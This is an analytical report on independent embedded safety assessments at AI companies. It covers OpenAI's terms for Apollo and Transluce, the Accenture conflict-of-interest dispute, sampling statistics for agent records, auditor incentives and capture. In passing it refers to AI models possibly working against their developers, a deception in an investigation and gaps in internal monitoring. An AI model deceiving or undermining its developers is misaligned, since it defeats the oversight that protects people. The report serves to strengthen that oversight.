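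The rules on talking to staff are tighter. OpenAI selects the employees with whom Apollo may discuss confidential matters, and Apollo may suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that the parties must keep a record of formal conversations. According to Von Arx, none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message one another. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can seek formal statements from the company about things they have learned informally.

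OpenAI also reviews and approves the people Transluce sends, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Similarly, Charnock and colleagues note that governments must consent to the individual inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assigns to them, partly to protect industrial secrets. Inspections can therefore be serious even when the host approves the inspectors, although this power would let a host keep out someone with a reputation for being difficult.

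METR's residency at Anthropic is closer to the nuclear model because it starts from the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment staff have, though Anthropic still grants that access voluntarily.

### The argument over "employee-like" access

When OpenAI announced its programme in November, critics compared the terms with Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Von Arx asked people to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved coworkers. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that the access was "nothing like employee level". He added that none of the assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce described the access in its own pilot as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

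In its announcement, OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised. Assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI responded to the critics by pointing to the lack of standards for embedded evaluation.

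The critics have the stronger argument, even if OpenAI is right that there are no standards, because Altman chose the phrase himself and one of OpenAI's own assessors says the access it gets does not match it. OpenAI has a stronger defence in the White House accord, which calls only for an independent outside auditor or evaluator. thezvi considers it plausible that the programme satisfies the accord.

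"Employee-like" is a loose phrase, though, because employees of a large company differ greatly in what they can see, and few can see everything. Charnock and colleagues specify that they mean senior alignment researchers or employees who carry out similar risk assessments. A developer that accepted this definition could still refuse an assessor the payroll records but would have trouble refusing the messages in which its safety team discusses a monitoring failure.

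The dispute sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Chen also said OpenAI was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while discussions were continuing. According to Infobae, Chen said that the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

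These statements conflict less than their tone suggests. Sharing the largest run could be impressive even if it is only one part of one model's training, and Chen's word "initial" leaves room for more access later. But OpenAI's announcement had promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage alone, so a single run would be less than promised. Infobae noted that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Without one, outsiders cannot tell where the limit on Apollo's access is.

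Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, calling the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" and predicting that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. The four claims Apollo is testing partly support this view. With one training run, Apollo could examine whether that run rewarded a model for working against its developers and whether the model's reasoning during the run would have revealed an attempt to do so. But it could say almost nothing about whether OpenAI's models have tried this in the company's daily work, because the evidence for that claim is in the records of internal use.

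According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo signed anyway and called the pilot an ambitious first step. It presumably judged that partial access with the right to complain was better than no access. Its head of research complained publicly within three weeks of the announcement.

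### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

The three employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 all worked on safety and, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for two of the outside investigators.

An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired the three for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Korbak and a second employee, Mikita Balesni, said the reason was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. In a public post, the company said it was committed to embedding external assessors and that close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

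Balesni also wrote that former colleagues who stayed were confused about what to believe, afraid to speak, and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed employees or third parties. He feared that this would let OpenAI "cut corners on safety behind closed doors".

After the November announcement, Balesni said that in the week he left, he had watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He said nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

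CNBC's report does not identify the information at issue or the conversations in which the employees may have shared it, so it does not settle who is right. Both accounts could be true, since an employee who gives an investigator a useful document without permission has helped the investigation and broken the rule. OpenAI has good reason to punish careless handling of secrets, and the two former employees have an interest in how the public sees their departure. Balesni's report of fear among the staff is second-hand.

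Still, what employees tell an assessor depends on what they think happened. If they believe that OpenAI fired three people for talking to evaluators, they will be careful around evaluators even if the belief is false. People who know something damaging have the most to lose, so an assessor could have many friendly interviews without learning what those people know. The assessor also could not easily measure how much was withheld, because there is no record of what employees decide not to say.

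The approved-staff list could make employees more or less candid. An employee on the list has explicit permission to talk, which should be reassuring after October. Anyone else who approaches an assessor knows that OpenAI will hear about it before they can discuss anything of substance, which is a serious obstacle for an engineer whose concern is about a manager. The NRC's resident inspectors, by contrast, regularly receive allegations from plant workers as part of their job. A developer that wanted candour could write down what any employee may tell an assessor and provide a way to raise concerns without management seeing them.

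### Protecting the host's secrets

Developers have real secrets, and without strong protection for them they would have a good excuse to share little. Other industries have ways to let outsiders study sensitive material without taking it away, and Charnock and colleagues draw on several of these.

The simplest protection is for the assessor to work on a computer that the host company owns and manages, so that no files end up on another organisation's network. Apollo and Transluce work on OpenAI's equipment. In American patent lawsuits, experts read the opposing party's source code on that party's secured computers, in its lawyers' offices. They may not take copies, and someone logs every inspection.

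Supervised rooms also allow control over the physical surroundings. A bank under inspection by the European Central Bank must give the inspectors secured offices and individual workstations in a lockable room. Visitors to American facilities for highly classified intelligence hand over their phones and other electronics, and those without clearance have an escort at all times. IAEA inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" within a nuclear site, and officials of the inspected country may accompany them.

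Least-privilege permissions give each user only the access their task requires. European Central Bank inspectors, for example, receive read-only access to the relevant systems. Charnock and colleagues reconcile least privilege with employee-like access by matching an assessor's permissions to those of the host's staff who do the same work.

Logging what the assessor opens and does lets the host notice access outside the agreed scope and cancel an account quickly. The host can also screen material before it leaves the building, as research centres that hold confidential health data do. Lawyers may review the assessor's notes, or a third party may hold them in escrow. Cooling-off periods deal with what assessors remember when they leave.

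These measures make deep access less risky for the host, but they also let it watch the investigation. If an assessor searches for an incident on a company laptop, the log shows which one. An escort hears every question, and employees may be less frank in front of the escort. A host could reduce this problem by having its security team hold the logs and withhold them from the teams under assessment unless there is a suspected breach. Read-only access protects the host's systems while revealing little about what the assessor suspects.

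Least privilege is the hardest principle to reconcile with an open-ended search. It grants only the permissions a task requires, so someone must define the task first, but auditors are placed inside a company partly to find problems nobody thought to list. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments eventually to reach these "unknown unknowns". A workable compromise is to start the auditor with the permissions of an internal risk assessor and extend them quickly on request. This fails if every extension takes weeks to negotiate.

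### Announced and unannounced checks

An assessment can take place at a time the developer chooses, on a regular schedule, after an event such as an accident, or without warning at a time the assessor chooses. An announced check is often more efficient because staff can gather the records and free up the engineer who understands the system. This suits an assessment of how a monitor works in principle. But advance notice also gives the company time to clear a backlog of unread alerts or tighten a permission that had been too broad for months.

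Under Section 50.70 of the American nuclear rules, a reactor operator must ensure that its employees and contractors do not tell others at the plant that an authorised inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Staff know that the plant has a resident inspector, but they should not know in advance when the inspector will visit a particular control room.

The equivalent at an AI company might be an unannounced query. A resident with standing access to the monitoring logs could pull last night's alerts and see how many of them a person had reviewed. The company would have little chance to prepare, since the events would already have happened. Surprise would help less with old training records, because a company that keeps reliable logs can't easily alter those records without leaving signs.

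An assessor who needs permission for each new dataset gives the company notice with every request. Transluce's published terms allow it to ask for more access but do not mention unannounced checks. It could still choose, without warning OpenAI, which transcripts to read from the material it already has. METR's wider access at Anthropic should allow more checks of this kind. None of the assessments completed in 2026 compared announced with unannounced checks, so the case for unannounced checks at AI companies rests on reasoning and on practice elsewhere.

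### What a sample of records can show

Agents produce far more records than people can read, so assessors have to sample. How much they can conclude from a sample depends on who chose it.

Suppose that a fraction p of a company's agent records shows a problem. A record drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p. If the assessor draws n records from a much larger collection, all of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one problem is therefore

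1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1,000 of a million records (0.1%) show a problem, an assessor who reads 1,000 records at random has about a 63% chance of finding at least one problem. To raise the chance to 95%, the assessor would have to read about 3,000.

When a sample of n records contains no problems, the same formula gives an upper bound on the true rate of problem records, p. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of approximately 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. After 1,000 clean records, the bound is 0.3%, which would still allow for about 3,000 problem records in the million.

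Both calculations assume that the reader recognises every problem they see. If the reader notices only half of them, the 63% falls to about 39% and the bound doubles to 6/n. This matters when AI agents do the reading, since one summary in METR's Hugging Face investigation did not make a deception clear.

They also assume that every record had the same chance of selection, which is not true when the host picks the sample. Suppose OpenAI or any other developer supplied 1,000 records from a month in which nothing went wrong. The chance of finding a problem would be zero, however common problems were in other months, so a clean result would put no limit on p. If the host supplied a larger batch and the assessor sampled from it at random, the formulas would hold only for that batch.

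This can happen even if the host is honest. METR and Redwood estimated that about a tenth of agent activity was missing from the transcripts they received from OpenAI. If an assessor drew 1,000 records at random from the remaining nine-tenths and found no problems, the upper bound on the share of those records with problems would be 0.3%. But every missing record could show a problem, so the bound for all records would be 0.9 × 0.3% + 10%, or about 10.3%. Reading more of the available transcripts could not bring it below 10%. The worst case is unlikely, but unlogged activity may well be riskier than the rest. Records that a host withholds for security reasons may be riskier too, if they come from its most capable models.

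An assessor can avoid much of this by asking for a complete index of the records and, once the host has finalized it, choosing records from it at random. The assessor then needs to check the index against another source, much as METR's investigators checked the transcripts against the agents' message board.

OpenAI says that METR, in its next alignment assessment at the company, will be able to sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. If METR samples the run at random and finds no misalignment, it can calculate an upper bound on the rate of misalignment in that run, but not in OpenAI's other training runs or in the agents its staff use every day.

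## Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the auditor

An assessor who draws records at random does not depend on the developer to select them, but the developer may still have chosen the assessor, negotiated the terms and paid the fee. A developer with these powers can influence an assessment without telling anyone what to write.

### Influence without an order

A company that can choose among several auditors can favour one whose earlier reports were mild or whose methods are unlikely to find the company's weaknesses. An auditor who loses work this way may soften the next report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from "shopping for favorable auditors".

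The host can also limit an audit by giving the auditor little time. The biosafety nonprofit SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, but that it received four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions and conflicts of interest, the minimum is often 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power".

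Wanting a contract renewed can put pressure on an auditor even if the host company makes no threat. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might wonder after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

An auditor that also sells the host other services has more to lose by displeasing it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. According to the paper, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

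Individual assessors have interests of their own. Some come from AI companies and still own shares that they can't sell yet. If an assessor held $2 million of a developer's shares, and a finding delayed a release and cut the share price by 5%, the assessor would lose $100,000. Shares in a rival would instead tempt an assessor to be too harsh. An assessor who hopes to work for the developer one day also has a reason to please it, even if the auditing firm has none.

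### When a false clean report pays

A simple inequality describes the auditing firm's position. Let V be the value of what the firm would lose by reporting honestly, p the chance that someone exposes a false report, and C what exposure would cost the firm. A false clean report pays when

V > p × C.

Suppose a firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from auditing a developer and $3 million a year from consulting for it, and expects both to continue for five years. If an honest report would end the relationship, V is $20 million, ignoring interest. The firm puts the chance of exposure at 10% and its cost, in penalties and lost clients, at $100 million. The expected cost of lying is $10 million, so the firm expects to be $10 million better off with a false report than an honest one. Each row of the table changes one thing in this example.

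| Reform | Term it changes | V | p × C | Does a false report pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $20m | 10% × $100m = $10m | Yes |
| The host cannot end the audit contract for five years | V | $15m | $10m | Yes |
| The auditor may not sell the host other services | V | $5m | $10m | No |
| An outside body assigns and pays the auditor, who has no other business with the host | V | About $0 | $10m | No |
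| More frequent back-checks | p | $20m | 30% × $100m = $30m | No |
| Heavier penalties | C | $20m | 10% × $250m = $25m | No |

In this example, a fixed contract doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because the developer can still withdraw the consulting work. Banning the auditor from selling other services does remove it, but only while a false report is reasonably likely to be exposed. If the probability of exposure, p, fell to 4%, the expected cost of lying would be $4 million, and keeping the audit contract would be worth more than that. Bonuses for accuracy raise C, the cost of being caught, because an auditor caught in a false report also loses the bonus.

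Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal shows one weakness in this reasoning, because the risk of destroying the firm did not deter its auditors. Perhaps they thought exposure was unlikely. Or perhaps the people handling the account gained from the fees while the whole firm carried the risk, and penalties on a firm deter its auditors only if they affect those auditors personally.

Few auditors calculate whether to lie, and pressure more often affects their judgement calls, such as whether a gap in monitoring is moderate or serious. Nobody can easily prove that a lenient rating was false, so p may stay near zero even when a second assessor repeats the work. AI has no accepted scale for how serious such a gap is, so reforms that reduce V look more promising there than reforms that raise p.

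### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on these reforms comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid the private firm that measured its pollution.

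Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into a reform group of 233 and a comparison group of 240, and followed them for two years. In the comparison group, plants went on hiring their own auditors. In the reform group, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
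- Independent technical staff returned to a random selection of plants and repeated some of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these back-checks.

The old system produced largely fictitious numbers. Auditors in the comparison group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a major air pollutant, while the back-checks put the true share at 59%. Many of the reported readings were just under the legal limit, but few of the true readings were.

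Under the reforms, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the reforms. The improvement therefore can't simply be due to more honest firms auditing those plants.

In a separate survey at the end, the reformed plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. The reduction matters because an accurate report does little for the people living nearby if nobody acts on it.

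The trial cannot show which reform caused the improvement, because every plant in the reform group received all of them. Random assignment and central payment reduced V, back-checks raised p, and accuracy pay raised C. The fee also covered the cost of a proper audit, which can improve a report even when the auditor never intended to lie. Accuracy pay began a year after the other reforms, so one can compare the two years, but any difference could also reflect the year auditors had had to learn that the back-checks were real. On this evidence, a developer that adopted central payment alone could not expect the 80% improvement.

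The trial is a better guide to the direction of the effect in AI than to its size. The auditors in Gujarat compared physical measurements with numerical limits, and a second technician could repeat the measurements. The state also had enough auditing firms to make random assignment meaningful. There is no such limit for judging whether an AI company's monitors are adequate, and few organisations could do the work.

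### Boeing's certifying employees

The Boeing employees who certify aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) face the same problem more personally, because Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them. Under a delegation that began in 2009, Boeing also selected them.

A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people, and published its findings in 2020. It had obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the certifying employees who responded perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

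These figures record what employees perceived, so they do not show how many approvals changed because of pressure or whether pressure on these employees caused the crashes. But if nearly a third of respondents were worried about speaking up, the number of formal complaints would have been a poor measure of the problem.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects for this work and assign each one an FAA adviser. The Act also protects the employees' communication with the agency and makes supervisors who interfere liable to civil penalties.

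The Act left the employees on the manufacturer's payroll. An expert panel created under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but not eliminated them. The panel singled out salaries and the ranking of staff for temporary layoff. In the terms of the inequality, Congress increased the penalties managers faced for misconduct, but managers still controlled much of V.

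METR's and Accenture's assessors work for separate organisations, so the Boeing evidence doesn't closely match their position. It is more relevant to proposals to let a developer's own safety staff certify its models for a regulator. It also suggests that a right to speak to the authorities will not fully protect employees whose salary the host controls.

### The dispute over Accenture

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". It said it was paying directly because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long term money should come from pooled or government sources. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic had already proposed this in its Advanced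 AI Framework in June.

Critics have more reason to worry about Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude models to large organisations. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture would train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Claude. Anthropic also described a joint product to help chief information officers introduce AI across their engineering teams.

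The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published on the day Anthropic named Accenture, called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP reported that the signatories set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings.

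Nothing reported about the deal suggests that Anthropic owns Accenture or that the fee depends on the results. But Accenture does not meet the condition on other business, because its partnership with Anthropic involves 30,000 Accenture staff, which is significant. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

There is still a case for using Accenture. It has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's evaluation fees more easily than a small evaluator could, and a scandal would damage its reputation with all those clients. Anthropic also needs Accenture to help sell Claude, so punishing Accenture for a harsh report would put Anthropic's own sales at risk.

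However, a serious finding about Claude could reduce sales from which both Accenture and Anthropic profit, so Accenture could lose money by reporting one even if Anthropic welcomed it and renewed the contract. The two companies could reduce this conflict of interest by ensuring that nobody who works on the evaluation, or sets the evaluators' pay, has a bonus tied to Claude sales, but they could not remove it while Accenture both evaluates Claude and profits from its sales.

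Sending Accenture to a different developer might not help much. Constellation Research noted that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic.

### What remains when the auditor refuses payment

METR takes no fees from AI companies and pays for its work with donations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. According to Tom's Guide, METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

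Refusing fees removes a large part of V but leaves the value of access. METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. The Hugging Face investigators let concern about future invitations influence some of their drafting, so an unpaid assessor can evidently feel this pressure.

Personal ties are harder to remove. METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies. METR has disclosed that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

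Sacks's criticism exposes a real gap in rules that cover only fees, but ties of this kind do not show that a finding was wrong. METR's critical reports on both Anthropic and OpenAI are also some evidence of its independence, though readers cannot know what a less friendly investigator would have added.

Disclosure helps readers judge this risk but does not reduce it. METR says it has recently established a conflict-of-interest policy that balances "required skills and potential bias". METR is candid about the trade-off, but the policy would be more useful to readers if it also published how often it had excluded someone.

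### Approval of individuals and the power to dismiss

Even a company that doesn't pay its assessors may control who they are. After OpenAI announced its programme in November, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the company for approving, in many cases, each member of the research team and for setting different terms with different assessors. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest, which it disclosed, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

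OpenAI has legitimate reasons to check people who will see its secrets, including for conflicts of interest. It has most to fear from an assessor with ties to a competitor, but a reader of the report should be equally concerned about one who holds OpenAI shares or hopes for a job there. An outside body could check assessors for such ties to OpenAI and publish the result.

A veto would do less harm if the host could use it only on stated grounds, such as a security risk, and had to give the assessor's employer its reasons. The employer could then report how many people the host had rejected. Few readers would worry if the host rejected one candidate in 20 for security reasons, but rejecting the only two who had criticised its safety work would be more worrying.

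According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire is still independent, but the prospect of a purchase can influence an evaluator before any sale. Goodfire's owners would risk far more by offending a potential buyer than by losing one contract. This matters less while Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it would matter a great deal if the public began to rely on Goodfire's findings as an audit.

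An AI company's power to end an auditor's residency deserves as much attention as its power to begin one. American nuclear operators cannot dismiss their resident inspectors. AI developers could come closer to that position by agreeing to a minimum term and a long notice period.

When an American listed company changes its financial auditor, it must disclose the change and any recent disagreements between them, and the auditor writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI would still let a developer dismiss a poor assessor, but would make it harder to quietly dismiss one for causing it trouble. American law also makes a committee of the board, rather than the company's managers, responsible for appointing and paying the financial auditor. An AI developer could give its safety oversight body the same job, provided that body is independent of the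 executives.

### Conflict rules and cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for cooling-off periods when people move between industry and auditing in either direction. These periods would stop former developer staff from immediately assessing work they helped to create, and stop auditors from using an assessment to seek a job with the developer. Staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce contributed to the paper, so some of these rules would apply to their own employers.

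A cooling-off period can protect an assessor's judgement by barring them from later working for the developer they assessed. It can also protect the developer's trade secrets, but that requires barring the assessor from joining competitors. A contract written by the developer may include only the ban on joining competitors.

Under US banking law, a senior examiner who had lead responsibility for a bank for at least two months of their last year in the job may not take paid work from that bank for one year after leaving. The delay makes the promise of a job less valuable, so it weakens the examiner's incentive to go easy on the bank but doesn't remove it. The ban also doesn't affect an examiner who hopes to work at another large bank and wants a reputation for being reasonable.

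Applying both bans to AI would bar an assessor from working for the host or any of its competitors. The assessor might find no comparable job for a year, in a field where technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. The auditor or a common fund could pay the assessor's salary during the ban. Otherwise, many capable researchers would decline the posting.

Share ownership needs a separate rule. Ideally, assessors would sell their shares before they start, but employees of private companies often can't. An auditing organisation could instead bar assessors from auditing a developer whose shares they own. It should also bar them from auditing that developer's close competitors, because a damaging report on a rival might raise the value of their shares. With so few leading AI companies, these restrictions could leave a former employee with almost nothing to assess. Disclosure alone is more practical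 but doesn't remove the financial incentive.

### Four ways to pay for the work

The quickest arrangement is for the developer to pay the auditor, because it has the money and no new institution is needed. Anthropic reached a deal with Accenture within a week of its chief executive's pledge. The strongest objection is that the auditor's income then depends on the company whose failures it may have to publish. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom promotes a system of government-licensed evaluators, so he is also defending his own organisation's proposal.

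An evaluator funded by donations does not risk losing fees over its findings, and METR's recent fundraising shows that donations can support a substantial organisation. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. A more serious objection is that donors are accountable to nobody for what they fund, and some may have investments in the companies being assessed or strong opinions about them. An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies' executives can therefore still depend on people who have a stake in the result.

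Under a levy, all developers would pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund run by an independent nonprofit. For the range of spending they consider, $19 billion to $100 billion, that comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, close to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year over five years in its work with Accenture. The two figures cover different things, but they suggest that the fund might need a higher rate if it had to pay for residents as well as occasional assessments.

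The fund resembles Gujarat's central payment system and should reduce V in the same way. Its greatest weakness is that the companies might control it. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convene the founders and provide the first money. If contributions were voluntary, a company angered by a report could stop paying, so the fund would face the threat of lost income that the auditor faced before. A compulsory levy would prevent this only if companies couldn't choose who oversees them. In 2007, for example, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched federal supervisors by changing its legal status. Its new supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, depended on fees from the institutions it supervised.

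Government employment separates the auditor from the host most, because the host can neither choose the auditor nor stop the auditor's salary. Industry can still pay much of the cost. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and fees on banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Industry money threatens an auditor's independence much less when the companies paying it cannot withhold it.

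The hardest problem for government is recruiting auditors, since it would compete with developers for researchers whose pay it is unlikely to match. Politics can also influence a public auditor. According to CNBC, President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Officials under a president with that view might not welcome a finding that self-policing had failed.

Changing who pays would not by itself create more qualified auditors. Freedman estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Robin Bloomfield, who helped found the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of them, and random assignment achieves little when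 only two or three organisations can do the job.

This shortage is a reason to set different rules for different roles. A former employee of a developer who still holds shares in it could explain how a training system works without deciding how serious its faults are. People with no such interests would rate the faults and sign the report. They would depend on the former employee's explanation, so they would need enough technical knowledge to challenge it.

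Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. If developers continued to pay audit firms, this body would make those firms more likely to be exposed for bad audits and to face worse consequences if they were. To check the auditors' work well, it would need some of the same scarce experts that they do.

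## How long postings affect an auditor's judgement

A resident auditor may become less critical after a year in the host's offices, even if the host neither pays the auditor nor can dismiss them. The auditor will also have learned things in that year that a visitor could not. Studies from other industries give a fair idea of how much familiarity weakens an auditor's judgement, but a poorer idea of how much the extra knowledge improves it.

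### What an auditor gains and loses over time

A resident auditor gradually learns who designed a monitor and how the company handled a similar problem six months ago. Bank supervisors, for example, ask managers how they became comfortable with a risky decision, and a supervisor who remembers the manager's earlier decisions is more likely to notice a weak answer.

Auditors also need time to earn the staff's trust. An engineer who is worried about a training run probably won't tell a stranger, but might mention it to someone they have eaten lunch with for months. Such a warning may be the only sign of a problem that nobody has written down.

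A resident auditor who hears the same excuse for a weak control many times may stop noticing that the control is weak. Criticism is also more awkward when it embarrasses someone the auditor sees every day. Both sides know they will deal with each other again, so the company has a reason not to hide things and the auditor has a reason not to ask for too much.

A long posting can harm an auditor's judgement through capture, which can be material or cultural. In material capture, an overseer goes easy on a company in the hope of a reward, most often a well-paid job. In cultural capture, the overseer comes to share the company's outlook through constant contact with its staff. The legal scholar James Kwak, writing about the 2008 financial crisis, argued that regulators are more open to the views of people they identify with, people of higher status and people in their own social circle. An auditor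 at an AI developer may have studied the same subjects as its engineers, admire their work and already know several of them.

Cultural capture is hard to spot because it resembles learning. Suppose a new resident objects that a monitor skips short agent tasks, then drops the objection after six months. The resident may have learned that short tasks can do little damage, or may have heard the company's explanation so often that it began to sound right. One test is whether the resident can cite evidence that would persuade a competent outsider.

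### New inspectors in Florida's restaurants

In *A Tale of Repetition* (2018), the economists Jin and Lee compared the violations that new hygiene inspectors reported at Florida restaurants with those the previous inspectors had reported on a second visit. They adjusted for differences in how strict inspectors are and which faults they care about. The new inspectors still reported 13–18% more violations, probably because inspectors pay more attention the first time they see a restaurant.

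Improvements at the restaurant can't easily explain this result, though they could explain a fall in reported faults between an inspector's first and second visits. The new inspector arrives later, when the restaurant has had more time to fix its faults, and still reports more of them. The restaurant may have learned what its old inspector overlooked and become careless about those things, but that would also be a drawback of familiarity.

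Another Florida study supports the idea that attention matters. The state gave inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. Using inspections from July 2003 to June 2009, Lee and Jin found in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* that the device led to 11% more detected violations. Inspectors had evidently been missing faults that a reminder could help them find. A resident at an AI developer could use a checklist too, but no comparably long list exists of the known ways internal monitoring can fail.

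Restaurants are also much easier to understand than AI developers. An inspector can probably learn how a kitchen works in one visit, so these studies are weak evidence about sites where an auditor needs months to find the more serious faults. Recording more violations doesn't always mean a better inspection, because a new inspector may record trivial faults that an experienced one would rightly ignore.

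### Factory auditors who return

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One of the world's largest auditing companies carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 to check suppliers against codes of conduct covering issues such as child labour, pay and fire safety. Audit teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 per audit compared with an average of 6.5.

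Improvement at the factories is a more serious rival explanation here, because a returning auditor always comes to a factory that has been audited before. Short and colleagues therefore compared each factory with itself over time and estimated how the number of violations changed from one audit to the next, regardless of who did the auditing. Compared with a factory's first audit, auditors found on average 0.9 fewer violations at the second, 2.2 fewer at the third and 2.8 fewer at the fourth. The 4% difference remained after they allowed for this decline.

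The comparison shows that an auditor's own record could be misleading. If the same person carries out a factory's first and third audits, they might report 2.5 fewer violations in the third. On these averages, about 2.2 of that fall would have happened with any auditor, and only 0.3, roughly an eighth, would be due to familiarity. Some of the 2.2 may not be real improvement, since factories can learn to hide violations.

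The auditing company did not assign auditors at random, but it chose them mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor. This makes it less likely that the company sent returning auditors to the better factories. Short and colleagues could not establish why returning auditors reported less. They may have looked mainly where they had found faults before, or become friendly with the managers. A checklist could help with the first problem but would do little about the second.

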